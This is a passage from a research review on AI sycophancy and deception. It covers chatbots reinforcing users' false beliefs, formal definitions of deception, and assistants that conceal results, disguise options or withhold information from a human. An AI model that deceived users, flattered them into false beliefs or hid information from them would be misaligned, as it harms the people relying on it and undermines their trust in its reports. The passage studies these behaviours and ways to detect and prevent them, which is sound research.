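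A real person who knows about sycophancy in general may still not be an informed user in this sense. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* calls the distance from real conditions the paper's biggest caveat. Its headline overstates the result, which comes from simulations, not a formal proof.

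### Other people and other sources

Konigsberg adds a friend who talks to the user after her conversation with the chatbot, and measures "contagion" as the average gap between the friend's final belief and the belief the friend would have reached if the chatbot had been impartial. Informed users transmitted 85% to 95% as much contagion as naive users. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but hardly anyone else.

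This measure doesn't distinguish false beliefs from missing knowledge. An informed user who has learned to ignore a fully sycophantic chatbot still gives the truth a probability of 50%. In Konigsberg's model, she then makes up reports in proportion to her beliefs, so half of them support each view. After ten such reports, her friend gives the truth an average probability of 50%. If she had learned the truth, the average would be about 65% (own calculation). The measure counts this gap of 15 percentage points as contagion, although the user believes nothing false. Her friend, however, may come to believe something false, because he mistakes her guesses for new observations.

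Other extensions change the chatbot or give the user more sources of information. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Gallacher lets the chatbot's sycophancy respond to the user's satisfaction, which accelerates the spiral. That paper's own extension adds social contacts to examine whether a few well-connected people who are aware of the problem can stop false beliefs from spreading. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), the user can settle into either a delusional or an accurate view, and strong enough outside evidence can move her from one to the other. The user simulated by Chandra and colleagues has no outside evidence because she learns only from the chatbot.

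### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths study a slightly different kind of sycophancy. The user has seen some initial data and considers several hypotheses. She picks one, h*, with probability proportional to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and give her an example from the real world. The sycophantic one gives her an example of what she would see if h* were true, and she mistakes this for a real example.

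Suppose she gives a false hypothesis A a probability of 0.7 and the true hypothesis B a probability of 0.3. A predicts "yes" with probability 0.6, and B predicts it with probability 0.4. The chatbot then says "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Her belief in A rises to 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78 after a "yes" and falls to 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61 after a "no". On average, it is

0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61 ≈ 0.7,

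the same as before. An unbiased chatbot would say "yes" only 40% of the time, so her average belief in A would fall to about 0.68.

The general proof works the same way. Let p(h) be her current belief in h. The chatbot produces an example d with probability p(d) = Σ p(d | h*) p(h*), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses she might voice. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

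Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] = p(h),

where this sum runs over all possible examples. Her average belief in each hypothesis therefore doesn't change, whichever one is true.

Her own belief still changes. If A and B predict different things, repeated examples eventually make her almost certain of one of them. Since her average belief in A has to stay at 0.7, she has a 0.7 chance of settling on A and a 0.3 chance of settling on B. Her entropy falls from 0.88 bits to nearly 0, but she is no more likely to favour the truth than she was at the start. With unbiased examples, she would become certain of the hypothesis closest to the process that produces them, which is B.

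Batista and Griffiths point out that this requires no confirmation bias on her part. The examples would not look suspicious either, because "yes" comes up exactly as often as she expects. She would notice the problem only if she compared each example with the hypothesis she had just voiced.

### The rule-discovery experiment

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online and asked them to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the other two.

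Many people guess that the numbers increase by 2. The sequence 8-10-12 fits this guess as well as the true rule, whereas 2-8-14 refutes the guess. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which differed in the chatbot's instructions:

| Condition | The chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Use a fixed list of random even-number sequences | 29.5% |
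| Rule disconfirming | Give sequences that fit the true rule but not the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Give sequences that fit both the true rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Conduct the task, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

Average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the rule-confirming condition and by 5.4 in the default condition. It fell by 20.6 points in the rule-disconfirming condition and by 56.8 with random sequences. Even among participants who failed to find the rule, confirmation raised confidence by 10.5 points, while disconfirmation lowered it by 15.8.

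The confirming chatbot never showed a sequence that broke the true rule, so it resembles the chatbot that selects only true facts in Chandra and colleagues' model. Participants in the agreeable condition found the rule at least as often as those with the default chatbot, which suggests that the choice of sequences mattered more than praise.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Discovery rates didn't differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming conditions (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default and confirming conditions had equivalent discovery rates, but their test treated any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a margin twice the default chatbot's discovery rate.

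The advantage of random sequences over the default chatbot is much clearer, at 23.6 percentage points. More people dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. Counting an extra 16% of the random group as failures would still leave its discovery rate near 25%. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task is abstract and has low stakes, unlike beliefs about politics or one's own life. The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to the default one was worse than thinking alone.

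### A test with real decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite both papers as grounds for concern and make that comparison. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then made their decision.

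The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It brought them significantly closer in 10 tasks and pushed them significantly further apart in only one. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to drive people apart.

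Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It brought people together less than the ordinary one did, an effect in the direction that the two models predict. But it didn't push people significantly further apart than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that its replies contained enough useful information to outweigh the sycophancy. This is compatible with the simulations, in which most naive users still learn the truth when half of the replies are impartial.

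The experiment measured average effects of conversations about specific decisions, so it provides little evidence about rare spirals over weeks of use. Konigsberg cites a study of such spirals by Moore and colleagues, who examined chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The study included only users who reported harm, so it can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also raises the possibility that some users would have become deluded whatever the chatbot said, since television and radio have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

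## Definitions based on intention, regret and side effects

Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that leads some users to false beliefs. Whether it deceives them depends on how deception is defined. Some researchers define it by what the speaker is trying to achieve, and others by what happens to the listener's beliefs and decisions. Still other researchers treat false beliefs and lost knowledge as accidental side effects, like a vase that a robot breaks while crossing a room.

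### Intention

A standard philosophical definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt formalised this mathematically in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the formal definition and use it to train agents in two small games.

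The definition relies on structural causal games, which are diagrams of what influences what in a game. Some variables are set by chance, some are decisions, and some are the players' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when making it. Once the players' policies and the chance outcomes are fixed, every variable has a definite value. A modeller can then change one variable and work out what each player would have done instead.

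In one example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. An opponent sees the army's choice and decides whether to attack. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The army earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

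In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army earns 2 this way, whereas by retreating it would earn 1. It deceives the opponent about its strength because it meets three conditions:

1. **The army intentionally causes the opponent's decision.** A player intends an outcome if it would be content with a different policy were that outcome guaranteed. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and earn 3, so it defends in order to prevent an attack.
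2. **The opponent has a false belief.** A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. The opponent holds back, as it would from an army it had seen to be strong, and it would have attacked one it had seen to be weak.
3. **The army doesn't believe the statement itself.** It has seen that it is weak, and it doesn't act on a belief that it is strong.

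These conditions exclude misleading someone by accident (own reading). An assistant that reports a successful installation because its gauge is broken believes its own report, so it fails the third condition. A weak army that simply prefers to fight fails the first condition. It leaves the opponent with the same false belief, but it would defend even if no attack were coming.

Concealment is harder to classify, because the definition infers beliefs from actions. Suppose the assistant in the CUDA case wants the human to leave the machine idle, so it installs the package with logging off. She then leaves the machine idle, as she would if she had seen that the package was missing, but she would have run the experiment if she had seen that it was installed. Under the second condition, she therefore believes that the package is missing, although she would say that she doesn't know. If the installation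 worked, this belief is false and the assistant has deceived her.

Now suppose she can also check the machine by hand, which lowers her payoff by 0.1. Checking is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, so she checks. She would not have checked if she had already seen either answer, so she now has no belief about the package and the assistant hasn't deceived her. The two versions differ only in her options, since the log is blank in both.

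The definition also allows an agent to deceive someone whose beliefs are calibrated. An opponent who knows that the army always defends will correctly assign a 90% probability to the army being strong. The opponent still counts as believing that the army is strong, because it acts on that assumption, so the army deceives it in the 10% of cases where the army is weak. The propositions of Emmons and colleagues about calibrated humans therefore don't rule out deception in this sense.

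The best argument for requiring intention is that errors and deception need different remedies. Repairing a broken gauge stops its false reports, but an agent that gains from someone's false belief has a reason to find another way to create it if the first is blocked.

Critics doubt that anyone can establish what an AI system intends. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Deception* that some studies treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, although it is uncertain whether such reasoning reveals any. The causal definition avoids this difficulty because it refers only to behaviour, but it requires knowing what the agent would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed. One can calculate this in a game with a few states, but might have to retrain a large model in a world where the human's decision is fixed.

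Sahbane and colleagues compared path-specific objectives and shielding as ways to prevent deception in their games. Path-specific objectives remove the arrow from the agent's decision to the other player's decision during training, so the agent can't learn to influence the other player. Shielding checks each better policy for deception in every possible situation and adopts the policy only if it finds none.

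Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game, while training without them produced the deceptive one. In the second game, one player bets on a number that only the agent can see. The agent usually benefits from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. Shielding again found the best honest policy. With path-specific objectives, the agent learned nothing, because the only way it can earn a reward in this game is by influencing the bet. Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Both games last one step, the other player's policy is fixed, and checking every situation would be impractical in a realistic task.

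### Effects on the listener

Not all philosophers think deception requires intention. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes accounts in which a person can deceive without knowing that the belief they cause is false, or by preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) leaves out intention and measures deception by how much worse off a conversation leaves the listener.

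They argue that counting false statements is not enough. A true statement can mislead, as when a seller mentions that a house has many bathrooms and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. A false statement can also bring a listener closer to the truth. If a seller claims that a small house with many bedrooms is big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms. Some omissions are also unavoidable, because nobody can describe a house completely.

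Their measure is the listener's regret:

Regret = Σ E[r(s, a) | prior beliefs] − Σ E[r(s, a) | beliefs after the messages so far].

Here, s is the true state, a is the listener's action, r is the listener's reward, and the sums run over the steps of the interaction. The first sum is the reward the listener would have earned by acting on their prior beliefs throughout. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's explanation of it requires the order used here.

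In the paper's example, Sam is selling a house and Luca has to decide whether to view it. Suppose Luca wants a garage and thinks there is a 30% chance that the house has one. A viewing is worth 2 to him if there is a garage and −1 if there isn't. Without talking to Sam, he would expect a viewing to be worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so he would stay at home. If Sam tells him that there is a garage, his belief rises to 90% and he goes.

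| The house | What Sam says about a garage | What Luca earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no garage | There is one | −1 | 1 |
| Has a garage | There is one | 2 | −2 |
| Has a garage | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Luca misses a house he would have liked, but regret is zero because he is no worse off than if he had never spoken to Sam. The measure therefore classifies concealment alone as neutral, at least when the listener draws no conclusion from silence. Observation interference uses a stricter baseline, which is what the assistant could have shown instead. Abdulhai and colleagues use theirs because a speaker with limited time has to leave things out, so a definition that counted every omission as a fault would find fault with everyone.

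The reward r can stand for success at the task or for the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. The choice matters for white lies, which may improve the listener's decisions while making their beliefs less accurate.

To find out which version matches ordinary judgement, the 2024 paper's authors asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in ten scenarios for each of three situations. The table gives the correlation of each measure with people's ratings:

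| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the effect on beliefs more closely than the effect on outcomes. The combined measure matched the ratings best, but its weights come from a regression on human ratings, which gives it an advantage over its two components. In the nutrition case, the combined measure accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings.

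The most serious problem is that regret doesn't depend on what the speaker knew. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's model, where the speaker sees the true state, but it does if an assistant honestly passes on a gauge reading that is right 90% of the time. In the CUDA case, the human gains 0.35 on average from this, whereas she would otherwise stay idle and earn 0. If the installation has failed, however, there is a 10% chance that the gauge reads "success" and she loses 2. Her expected regret in that state is 0.2, so the honest assistant counts as deceptive whenever the installation fails. Averaging over states would fix this example, but it would also let an assistant offset a harmful lie with enough useful truths.

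Abdulhai and colleagues leave open whether people would call a conversation deceptive if it made someone's beliefs slightly worse overall but improved the ones that matter for the decision.

#### Measuring movement away from the truth

Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called belief misalignment. To calculate it, they add up the distances between the listener's beliefs and the truth for all the relevant facts after the conversation, subtract the same total from before it, and divide the result by the number of the speaker's utterances. When Sam invents a garage in a single sentence, Luca's belief that it exists rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The truth is 0, so belief misalignment is 0.6. If the garage did exist, the same sentence would score −0.6.

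The 2025 paper criticises "deceptive regret" for measuring how far beliefs move but not whether they move towards the truth. This is true of the formula the paper uses, which would give 0.6 in both of Sam's cases. The criticism doesn't apply to the original 2024 formula, which compares rewards and can use the accuracy of beliefs as the reward.

Twenty annotators rated 60 conversations between language models. Their ratings correlated with belief misalignment (0.788), the new version of deceptive regret (0.738) and a count of false statements (0.609). With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 is about 0.67 to 0.87 (own calculation), so belief misalignment's higher correlation than deceptive regret's may be due to chance.

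A measure of this kind can also serve as a training signal, which is a strong practical argument for defining deception by its effects. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to play the seller while keeping belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They report no significant loss of performance, although the average task reward was 0.40 instead of 0.53. A language model played the buyer, and a separate language model query estimated the buyer's beliefs, so the result doesn't establish that a human buyer would have been better informed.

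#### Benefit to the speaker

Chen and colleagues' survey adds a benefit to the speaker. They take the idea from research on animal signals, which biologists can call deceptive without attributing intentions to the animal. An assistant's signal to a human is deceptive under their definition if it meets these conditions:

1. Her resulting action brings the assistant an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is rational given her belief, under some model of how she decides.
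3. Her belief differs from the assistant's own belief.

The third condition compares her belief with the assistant's, not with the truth. Suppose an assistant wrongly thinks that an installation worked and tells the human that it failed, because it gains if she stays off the machine. She now believes something true, but the assistant has still deceived her. The intention-based definition would not count this as deception, since it requires a false belief. The survey is inconsistent on this point, because elsewhere it describes deception as inducing false beliefs, and for long interactions it requires beliefs that persistently diverge from reality.

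Chen and colleagues also distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content because it lacks the right information. Inventing a reference is not in itself deceptive, even if it impresses the user. It becomes deceptive if the model does it more often when doing so brings a benefit, does it reliably in similar situations, and thereby changes what people believe and do. Researchers can test these conditions experimentally without determining what the model intended.

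The survey lists sycophancy as a form of deception. The simulated chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model gains nothing from the user's reply, so it doesn't meet the first condition, but a real chatbot trained on users' approval can.

However, none of the three conditions requires the human to lose anything. An assistant that shares her goals gains whenever she does. If it simplifies a report and she makes the right decision based on a slightly inaccurate belief, the simplification counts as deceptive under a literal reading of the conditions.

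Chen and colleagues also cite Bayesian persuasion as an example of systematic deception, but it doesn't fit their definition. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's court case, the prosecutor and the judge start from the same prior and see the same test result, so their beliefs are identical and the definition's third condition isn't met.

### Side effects on knowledge and belief

An assistant can also leave someone misinformed without gaining anything from it. A designer can't list everything an assistant should avoid, so an assistant that pursues its stated objective may damage something the designer forgot to mention. Earlier AI safety research on this problem concentrated on physical damage. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends it to epistemic side effects, which are changes to what others know or believe that the assistant's objective doesn't explicitly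 call for.

These changes take several forms. If someone eats the cake in your fridge without telling you, your belief that you will have it after dinner becomes false. If someone changes your password, you no longer know how to open your account. Gaining a true belief can also be harmful. Suppose that during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, so he goes and catches the disease.

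McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because false beliefs are harder to predict and detect. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they can't inspect someone else's beliefs. She gives the example of a driver who is told to turn right, wrongly infers that the speaker has checked for cyclists, and hits one.

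#### Changing the assistant's reward

Klassen and colleagues model a robot assistant that completes a task before a human begins hers. The assistant sees everything, while she sees only part of the state. Each has a reward function of their own, unlike the players in an assistance game. The proposed change gives the assistant its usual reward r at every step, multiplied by a weight α₁, and adds a bonus at the last step:

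r′ = α₁ r + γ α₂ E[V(h, s)].

V(h, s) is the total reward that the human can expect from then on if the final state is s and she has observed h. The assistant may not know what she wants or how she will act, so E averages over the possibilities the assistant considers. The discount factor is γ, and α₂ is the weight on her reward.

The bonus can reflect epistemic effects because it depends on the observations h. If the floor is wet, a human who has seen a warning sign will walk around the water, and one who hasn't may slip. A bonus that depended on the state alone would be the same in both cases.

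#### The kitchen cases

The experiments take place in a small simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't observe what the assistant does. Most actions carry a penalty of 1 for the player who takes them.

In cases A to C, cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The assistant needs both to prepare a meal and can leave them in either cupboard afterwards. The human will then need the dishes in A and the utensils in B, and she looks first where they used to be. Case C is like A, except that she gives up after one cupboard.

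In case D, the floor is wet. She can't see this, but a "Wet Floor" sign stands in the middle of the kitchen. If the assistant takes its shortest path, it knocks the sign down. In case E, she only needs the fridge, but a cupboard contains expired food. If the assistant leaves the cupboard open, she sees the food, can't tell that it has expired, and eats it.

Klassen and colleagues compared an assistant that received the new bonus with two others. One had the ordinary reward. The other received a bonus calculated as if the human could see everything. The table gives the human's extra reward in each case:

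| Case | Ordinary reward | Bonus assuming that she sees everything | Bonus based on what she observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dishes, checks both cupboards | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: utensils, checks both cupboards | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: dishes, checks one cupboard | Never finishes her task | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward, the assistant puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. If it assumes that the human can see everything, it puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would be closer for her if she knew where to look. With the new bonus, it puts each item back where it was, which leaves it worse off by 4.

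The wet-floor case shows most clearly why it matters what the human can see. An assistant that assumes she sees everything expects her to notice the water, so it has no reason to protect the sign. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, the 2022 workshop paper by Klassen and colleagues that first presented these cases, explains that such a human wouldn't need a sign. The assistant with the new bonus walks around the sign, at a penalty of 2.

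This choice depends on the weights. In the experiments α₁ was 1 and α₂ was 4.01, so a fall that counts as −10 for the human counts as about −40 for the assistant. The assistant would take the detour even if it thought she had only a 6% chance of slipping. If α₂ were below 0.2, it would knock the sign over even if certain that she would fall (own calculation).

#### Why it works only sometimes

The assistant has to predict how the human will act, and in these experiments the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a future assistant might learn them by observing people. In Case C, the assistant's list didn't include a human who checks only one cupboard, but the assistant still left her able to finish, because putting things back also suits a human who won't search. It might not do so for a human whose behaviour differs from the listed policies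 in other ways.

The bonus also doesn't explicitly model her beliefs. If a false belief does her no other harm, the assistant has no reason to avoid causing it, even though many people consider false beliefs bad in themselves. For the same reason, the method has difficulty with a human who simply wants to find something out. Rewarding the assistant for keeping her beliefs stable wouldn't solve this, because her beliefs ought to change when the world does.

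A broader objection is that the definition alone can't identify which changes in belief are worth preventing, since almost everything an assistant does changes somebody's beliefs, usually harmlessly. In their experiments, Klassen and colleagues count a side effect as negative if it lowers the human's expected reward. They acknowledge that this criterion becomes difficult to apply when many people have conflicting aims, and they list finding a better one as an open problem.

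The definition also groups accidents with effects that help the assistant earn its reward. Under the 2022 paper's definition, deception is an epistemic side effect unless it is part of the objective. An assistant that accidentally knocks over a sign gains nothing from the human's resulting mistake, but in deceptive inflation, an assistant trained on approval gains from her mistake. Both cases would count as side effects because neither assistant's objective includes her beliefs.

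The bonus may also lead the assistant to do more than avoid harm, because it can earn a larger bonus by making the human better off than she was at the start. Klassen and colleagues describe a way to prevent this by capping the bonus at the value she could have expected in the initial state.

In case E, the assistant protects the human by closing the cupboard, so she never learns that it contains food. Warning her that the food has expired would also have protected her, but the assistant has no way to do so. The assistant that filters the package list also hides something because it can't explain it. The 2022 paper warns that systems which try to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, and gives the example of a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

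## Whether less information can serve the human

The closed cupboard and the filtered package list both leave the human with less to see but a better result. Emmons and colleagues describe two further cases in which withholding information raises the shared reward. In one, the assistant does it to learn what the human prefers, though asking directly would work better unless asking is burdensome. In the other, the human chooses unreliably, and whether she benefits from having less information depends on how one interprets a formula for human error. Information can do much more harm when some players have competing goals.

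### Learning what the human prefers

In Example 5.1, a human has to pick one of two nodes (machines in a cluster) to run a job. Each node is optimised for either graphics chips (GPU) or ordinary processors (CPU), with processors made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about the type of node and a little about the brand. The assistant isn't given either preference, but it observes which node she picks. Later it has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

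Sometimes both available nodes are CPU nodes, but the assistant can make one look like a GPU node on the display. The human then picks the type she prefers, and the assistant learns what to choose later. If she had seen the real nodes, she would have picked her favourite brand, and the assistant would have learned nothing about GPUs.

In the paper's formal version, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type is worth 10 later. If all preferences are equally likely and the two are independent, the possibilities compare as follows when both nodes are CPU nodes (own calculation):

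| What the players do | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the real nodes, and the human picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one node, and the human picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the real nodes, and the human uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The human picks her favourite brand and tells the assistant which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

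In the third row, the players have agreed that picking node 1 means "I prefer GPUs" and picking node 2 means "I prefer CPUs". The assistant has no private information in this game, so Theorem 4.2 guarantees that some optimal pair involves no interference, and this code provides one. But the code requires the human to ignore the brands in front of her, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

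They exclude such codes by requiring the human to act naively (Definition 3.7). When her choice doesn't affect the state, she then chooses the action with the highest expected immediate reward, even if another would give the assistant more information.

Proposition 5.2 states that in some POAG, every optimal policy pair has a human who doesn't act naively, an assistant that interferes at the action and policy levels, or both. At least one optimal pair in that game has a naive human and an interfering assistant. The result still holds if the assistant can send the human messages, because the human holds the missing information.

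#### Asking instead

One objection is that the assistant could simply ask the human what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking is reasonable for one decision but cumbersome for many. Their own model weakens this reply because the human's preferences stay fixed throughout the game, so a single answer about GPUs would settle every later choice between the two types of node. The assistant would need to ask many questions only if it had to learn many separate preferences, and then it would also need many disguises.

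With the disguise, the human gets her favourite brand only half the time, which lowers her immediate reward by 0.5, so asking is better whenever a question lowers her reward by less than that. The assistant might also learn which type she prefers by waiting, since a real choice between a GPU node and a CPU node may come up. The disguise is most attractive when questions interrupt important work, the later decision matters a great deal and no real choice is likely to arise in time. With the payoffs above, it beats guessing unless the assistant is already at least 95% sure which type she prefers (own calculation).

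Theorem 5.3 confirms that the assistant doesn't need to interfere if both players can send each other free messages long enough to contain everything they know. Some optimal pair of policies then has a naive human, who takes her observations at face value, and an assistant that doesn't interfere at either level. The theorem requires communication in both directions because the assistant might otherwise hide things to convey its own private information.

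Free messages take time in this model, because each arrives with the other player's next observation. If the assistant must act before the human can report what she has just seen, it may again do better with a test that gives her less information and the assistant more. Theorem 5.3 therefore has the same gap as Theorems 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7.

#### Whether the human may know

The disguise can work even if the human knows the assistant's policy. Suppose half of the GPU/CPU choices she sees are real. She should still pick the type she prefers, because the type matters in the real cases and she can't tell the brands apart in the disguised ones. Her beliefs can stay calibrated, although she won't know whether her job is running on a GPU.

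Disguising a node would fail if the assistant told the human each time that it had altered the display. She would know that both nodes had CPUs, so she would have no reason to pick the one that looked like her favourite type. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could be transparent about when they interfere and let users override the interference. An assistant that filters a package list could do this without losing anything, since the human would choose from the same list, but an assistant that disguises a node could not, because it relies on her not knowing which choices are real.

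### A human who chooses unreliably

In Example 6.2, a human about to run a terminal command must choose between two options, called flags. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, but she doesn't know which flag is better. The assistant can give her either the full manual page ("man"), which shows which flag is better and by how much, or the short page ("tldr"), which shows only which is better. If she sees tldr, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

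A perfectly rational human would pick the better flag after reading either page and earn 4 on average. The human in the example is Boltzmann-rational, so she picks the better of two options with probability σ(βd), where d is the difference in their expected value. With β = 1, her expected reward is

- **Short page:** 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.928
- **Full page:** ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) ≈ 3.862

If the full page shows that the better flag is worth 7, she almost never picks the wrong one. If it shows that the better flag is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the short page, which doesn't show which of these values applies, she picks the wrong one only 2% of the time. Showing her the short page still counts as interference, because the full page contains everything on the short page and has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward.

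The advantage disappears if the human is less reliable (own calculation):

| β | Chance of picking the better flag with the short page | Reward with the short page | Reward with the full page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 0.75 | 95% | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 98% | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The reversal happens between β = 0.75 and β = 0.8. An unreliable human makes many mistakes with the short page, including some when 7 is at stake. The full page makes her more careful in those cases, which outweighs the extra mistakes she makes when only 1 is at stake. Withholding therefore helps a human who would pick the better flag at least about 96% of the time with the short page, and harms a less reliable one.

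The possible loss is also larger than the possible gain. The short page is better by at most about 0.09, at β ≈ 1.3, but the full page is better by about 0.34 at β ≈ 0.25 (own calculation). An assistant unsure how reliable the human is would usually need to be confident that she is reliable before choosing the short page.

#### How the effect depends on β

Proposition 6.3 states that for every β above 0, there is a POAG without private information in which the assistant must interfere at both levels to get the best result from a Boltzmann-rational human. The proof uses the fact that multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on her choices as multiplying β by 10. With β = 0.1, for example, flags worth 10 and 70 produce the same behaviour as the original example with β = 1.

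For a fixed set of rewards, Proposition E.1 shows the opposite. If β is small enough, the human does at least as well with any given signal as without it. At β = 0 she picks at random, so information makes no difference. As β rises from 0, her expected reward initially grows at a rate equal to the variance of the options' values. With the short page, the values are 4 and 0, and their variance is 4. With the full page, the values are either 7 and 0, with a variance of 12.25, or 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance is 6.25. Information can only increase this average, because it spreads the values further apart without changing their means.

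Proposition E.2 covers large values of β and signals that reveal how much better the best option is but never change which option is best. The human then does worse with the signal than without it. Her mistakes become rare, and most of those that remain happen when she has learned from the signal that two options are close in value. The proposition as printed has the inequality the wrong way round, so it contradicts its proof and Emmons and colleagues' introduction to it. The result also requires the signal to change the differences in value between options, because a signal that raises the value of every option equally has no effect on her choices.

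A signal that sometimes changes which option is best doesn't meet the condition of Proposition E.2. If β is large enough, the human benefits from such a signal because she usually acts on it correctly.

#### Whether real people would gain

In the model, the short page helps the human because she stays careful when she doesn't know that the stakes are low. Emmons and colleagues instead explain the example by saying that a manual page is complicated and easy to misread, but the calculation doesn't include this. The human understands both pages perfectly, and her mistakes depend only on the difference in value between the flags. One line giving the exact values of both flags would therefore do as badly as the manual, and a long document that hid how much was at stake would do as well as the short page.

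Being careless when little is at stake may not be a mistake. Economists derive the same Boltzmann formula from a model of people who always choose what they like best. In that model, the human has reasons for her choice that the modeller can't see, such as being more familiar with one of the flags. If these unseen reasons follow a particular probability distribution, her choices have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities.

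On this interpretation, she picks the "worse" flag 27% of the time because her unseen reasons for preferring it outweigh a reward difference of only 1. If we count those reasons as part of her reward, the full page is better than the short one by about 0.14 at β = 1 (own calculation). Free information can never hurt her, because she is rational and deciding alone.

Both interpretations predict the same choices, so choice data alone can't show whether withholding helps. Researchers would need other evidence that people had made mistakes, such as whether they would change their choice after a second look. To test the explanation about complicated manuals, they would also have to vary the page's length separately from what it reveals about the stakes. Emmons and colleagues tested neither interpretation on people and list validation with human subjects as future work. The example proves that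 interference can be optimal for a Boltzmann-rational human, but it is not evidence that a real assistant should hide how much is at stake.

### Hiding products from a shopper

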